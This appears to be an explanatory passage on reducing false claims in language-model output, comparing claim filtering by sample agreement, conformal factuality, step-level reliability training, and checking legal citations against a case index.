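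A developer can remove doubtful claims without calibration, but then has no guarantee that the remaining claims are true. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* had Gemini 2.5 Flash write each biography, then ten more versions, and scored each claim by how strongly the other versions implied it. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Generating more than five extra versions barely improved the quality of the scores.

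That is a large gain in average accuracy, but a small one for someone who needs a document with no false claims. The biographies had about 25 claims each, so about 12 or 13 remained. At 90% accuracy, only about 27% of biographies of that length would have no false claims if errors were independent. The share could be higher if errors cluster, but the study does not report the actual figure. Conformal factuality filters claims in the same way, using calibration documents to determine how strict the filter must be.

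Luo and colleagues train a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write its answer from the reliable steps. Llama 3.1 8B's average F1@K rose from 61.5 to 71.8, more than with either reward, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 65.6 to 69.1. The method also made the Qwen models' answers more than 55% shorter. Teaching Qwen3-8B to refuse whole questions instead cut its score to 30.2, because a refusal leaves out reliable information along with the unreliable. These scores don't measure how many answers were free of false claims.

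For invented citations, a lawyer can do better by looking up every case in an index that should contain all real ones. This needs no calibration documents or confidence scores, and it works on the brief at hand rather than on average over many. It works as well for tax cases as for shipping cases, provided the index covers both, and it remains valid when the model changes. If the index lacks 1% of real cases, the lookup will wrongly flag at least one citation in about 39% of accurate 50-citation briefs. But that averages only one false flag for every two briefs, which a person can easily check by hand.

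The lookup only shows whether a case exists. In the New York trademark suit, it would have caught all 14 invented cases in the brief, but not the eight real ones that did not contain the words quoted from them. Catching those requires comparing each quotation with the text of the case, which a person or software can do. Checking whether a case supports the point it is cited for requires reading the case.
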